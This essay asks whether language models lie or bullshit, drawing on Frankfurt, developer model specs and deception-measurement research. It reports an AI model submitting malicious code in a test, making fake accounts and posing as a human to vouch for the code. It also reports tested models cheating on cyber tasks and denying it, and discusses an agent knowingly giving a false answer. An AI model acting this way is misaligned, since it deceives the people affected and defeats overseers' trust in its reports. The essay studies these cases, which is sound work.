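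Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* that a language model's false outputs are bullshit, not lies or "hallucinations", because the models can't be concerned with truth and developers design them to produce text that merely looks capable of being true. They distinguish "hard" bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead people about one's aims, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. They think ChatGPT's outputs are at least soft bullshit. They care about the word partly because such descriptions shape what the public and policymakers expect of the technology.

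The charge fits the invented reply best. It doesn't fit the agent's reply, because the agent's internal states distinguished the true answer from the false one, and the agent gave the false one when that served the task. Training for correctness also makes the general charge less convincing than it was in 2024.

The charge of *soft* bullshit is that a chatbot is indifferent to truth, but indifference is a fault only in someone who is supposed to care, such as a guide who claims to be informing people. If the chatbot makes no claims, its indifference is no worse than that of a thermometer or a pair of dice. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* similarly objects that the charge applies Frankfurt's concept to a system that isn't an agent.

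Bullshit doesn't require an assertion, since someone can bullshit by nodding wisely in front of a painting. But it does seem to require someone who has aims and misrepresents them. The company behind a chatbot may fit that description better than the chatbot does. If the company presents the chatbot as a source of information but cares only whether people keep using it, the company is bullshitting in Frankfurt's original sense, even if the chatbot has never asserted anything.

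### How developers talk about honesty

Developers already describe their models in terms of honesty. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the company's public description of how its models should behave around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model could violate it by concealing what it was doing, even if it asserted nothing false.

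Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI also now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". "The assistant" might be a character that a model plays, so OpenAI is now arguably asking for honesty from whatever plays that character. But a change of name is not enough evidence to infer a theory of assertion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, whereas Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasizes character and virtue. This difference matters because a system that asserts nothing could still follow a rule against false outputs, but it is harder to see how it could have an honest character.

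In a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI (2026), reported that this caused no real-world harm. The model had emailed the maintainers while posing as a human user. After an outside developer warned them about the code, the model set up another account and wrote an email vouching for the change. In October 2026, Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*.

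Some of that conduct, such as opening an account under a false identity, was deception by action, but the email vouching for the code looks like false testimony. If models can't assert, nobody lied to the maintainers, since neither Anthropic nor the institute wanted anyone to send those emails. But if the maintainers had accepted the code, they would have had as much reason to be angry as if someone had lied to them.

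It is less clear whether the model meant to deceive anyone. Someone who thinks the other people are characters in a simulation may only be playing along. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports evidence on both sides. When Anthropic replayed the early part of the run, the model began the attack 83% of the time, but only 13% after researchers edited its earlier reasoning to note that its actions might harm real people. That suggests the thought of harming real people could still deter it. In replays from the middle or late stages, however, it stopped in only 5% of runs, even when the transcript showed that the developers were real. AISI found that the model's mistaken justifications always implied that the target was simulated. This could be what AISI calls "motivated reasoning", though AISI couldn't confirm it. If so, the belief is a poor excuse, because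 people who talk themselves into a convenient belief are usually still to blame for acting on it.

AISI also accepted that its own design choices had partly enabled the behaviour, so Anthropic's use of the word "dishonesty" doesn't settle who is to blame. Nor is it strong evidence that models assert things, because a company can use the word to describe a pattern of behaviour without having a view about speech acts.

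### Deception without an assertion

People can condemn deception without believing that anyone asserted anything. A shopkeeper who rigs the scales cheats customers, although the scales assert nothing. The museum's agent is a harder case because nobody rigged it. We can still call its behaviour dangerous and demand that the museum stop using it. But to *resent* the agent, and not just the result, we would probably have to think it could answer for what it did.

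Researchers who measure deception disagree about how much they need to assume about the model. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) counts something as deception only if the model deliberately tries to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) makes no assumptions about beliefs and looks for behaviour that could mislead people. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) shows what can go wrong with judging by outputs alone. A system that tossed two coins to complete the sentences "I will/will not trade on insider information" and "I will/will not admit this to the user" would produce a plan to trade and hide it a quarter of the time. A test of the words alone would then classify the system as deceitful, though it has no aims.

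Researchers could test for the difference without deciding whether the museum's agent asserts anything. They could repeat the task with free places on Tuesday as well, so that a true answer would also complete it. If the agent then stopped claiming that the museum opens on Mondays, that would be evidence that it had used the falsehood as a means. A system that chose its words by tossing coins would keep producing the same proportion of falsehoods.

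*Telling FIBS* (2026) takes a middle course and tries to detect *knowing falsehoods* without asking about intent. A response contains one if it includes an "asserted" statement that the model believes to be false. Sometimes the transcript alone is enough to settle this. In other cases, researchers have to establish what the model learned in training, unless the fact is so well known that they can assume any model knows it. The museum's agent had read the closing day, so the transcript can settle whether its false reply was a knowing falsehood. The same is true of a model's false denial of something it has just done. According to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the UK institute found that all five frontier models it tested cheated on cyber tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked.

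Although the definition in *Telling FIBS* contains the word "asserted", the method probably doesn't depend on a theory of assertion. Researchers need to separate sentences that a response presents as fact from lines in a story, and people can do that whether or not the model makes claims. The method also doesn't assign blame. It would count the falsehood as a knowing one even though the museum ordered it.

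Developers can also train against deception by measuring its effect on the listener. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) used "belief misalignment", roughly how far a listener's beliefs end up from the truth, as a training signal over several turns, and significantly reduced deception. All three false replies about Monday would score equally badly on this measure. That is reasonable from the visitor's point of view, but the replies need different remedies. The museum can prevent many invented answers by improving its records, but this wouldn't have helped with the agent, which already had the right information.

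Penalising only false sentences would leave a loophole. The agent could truthfully tell the visitor that there are plenty of free places on Monday without mentioning that the museum will be closed.
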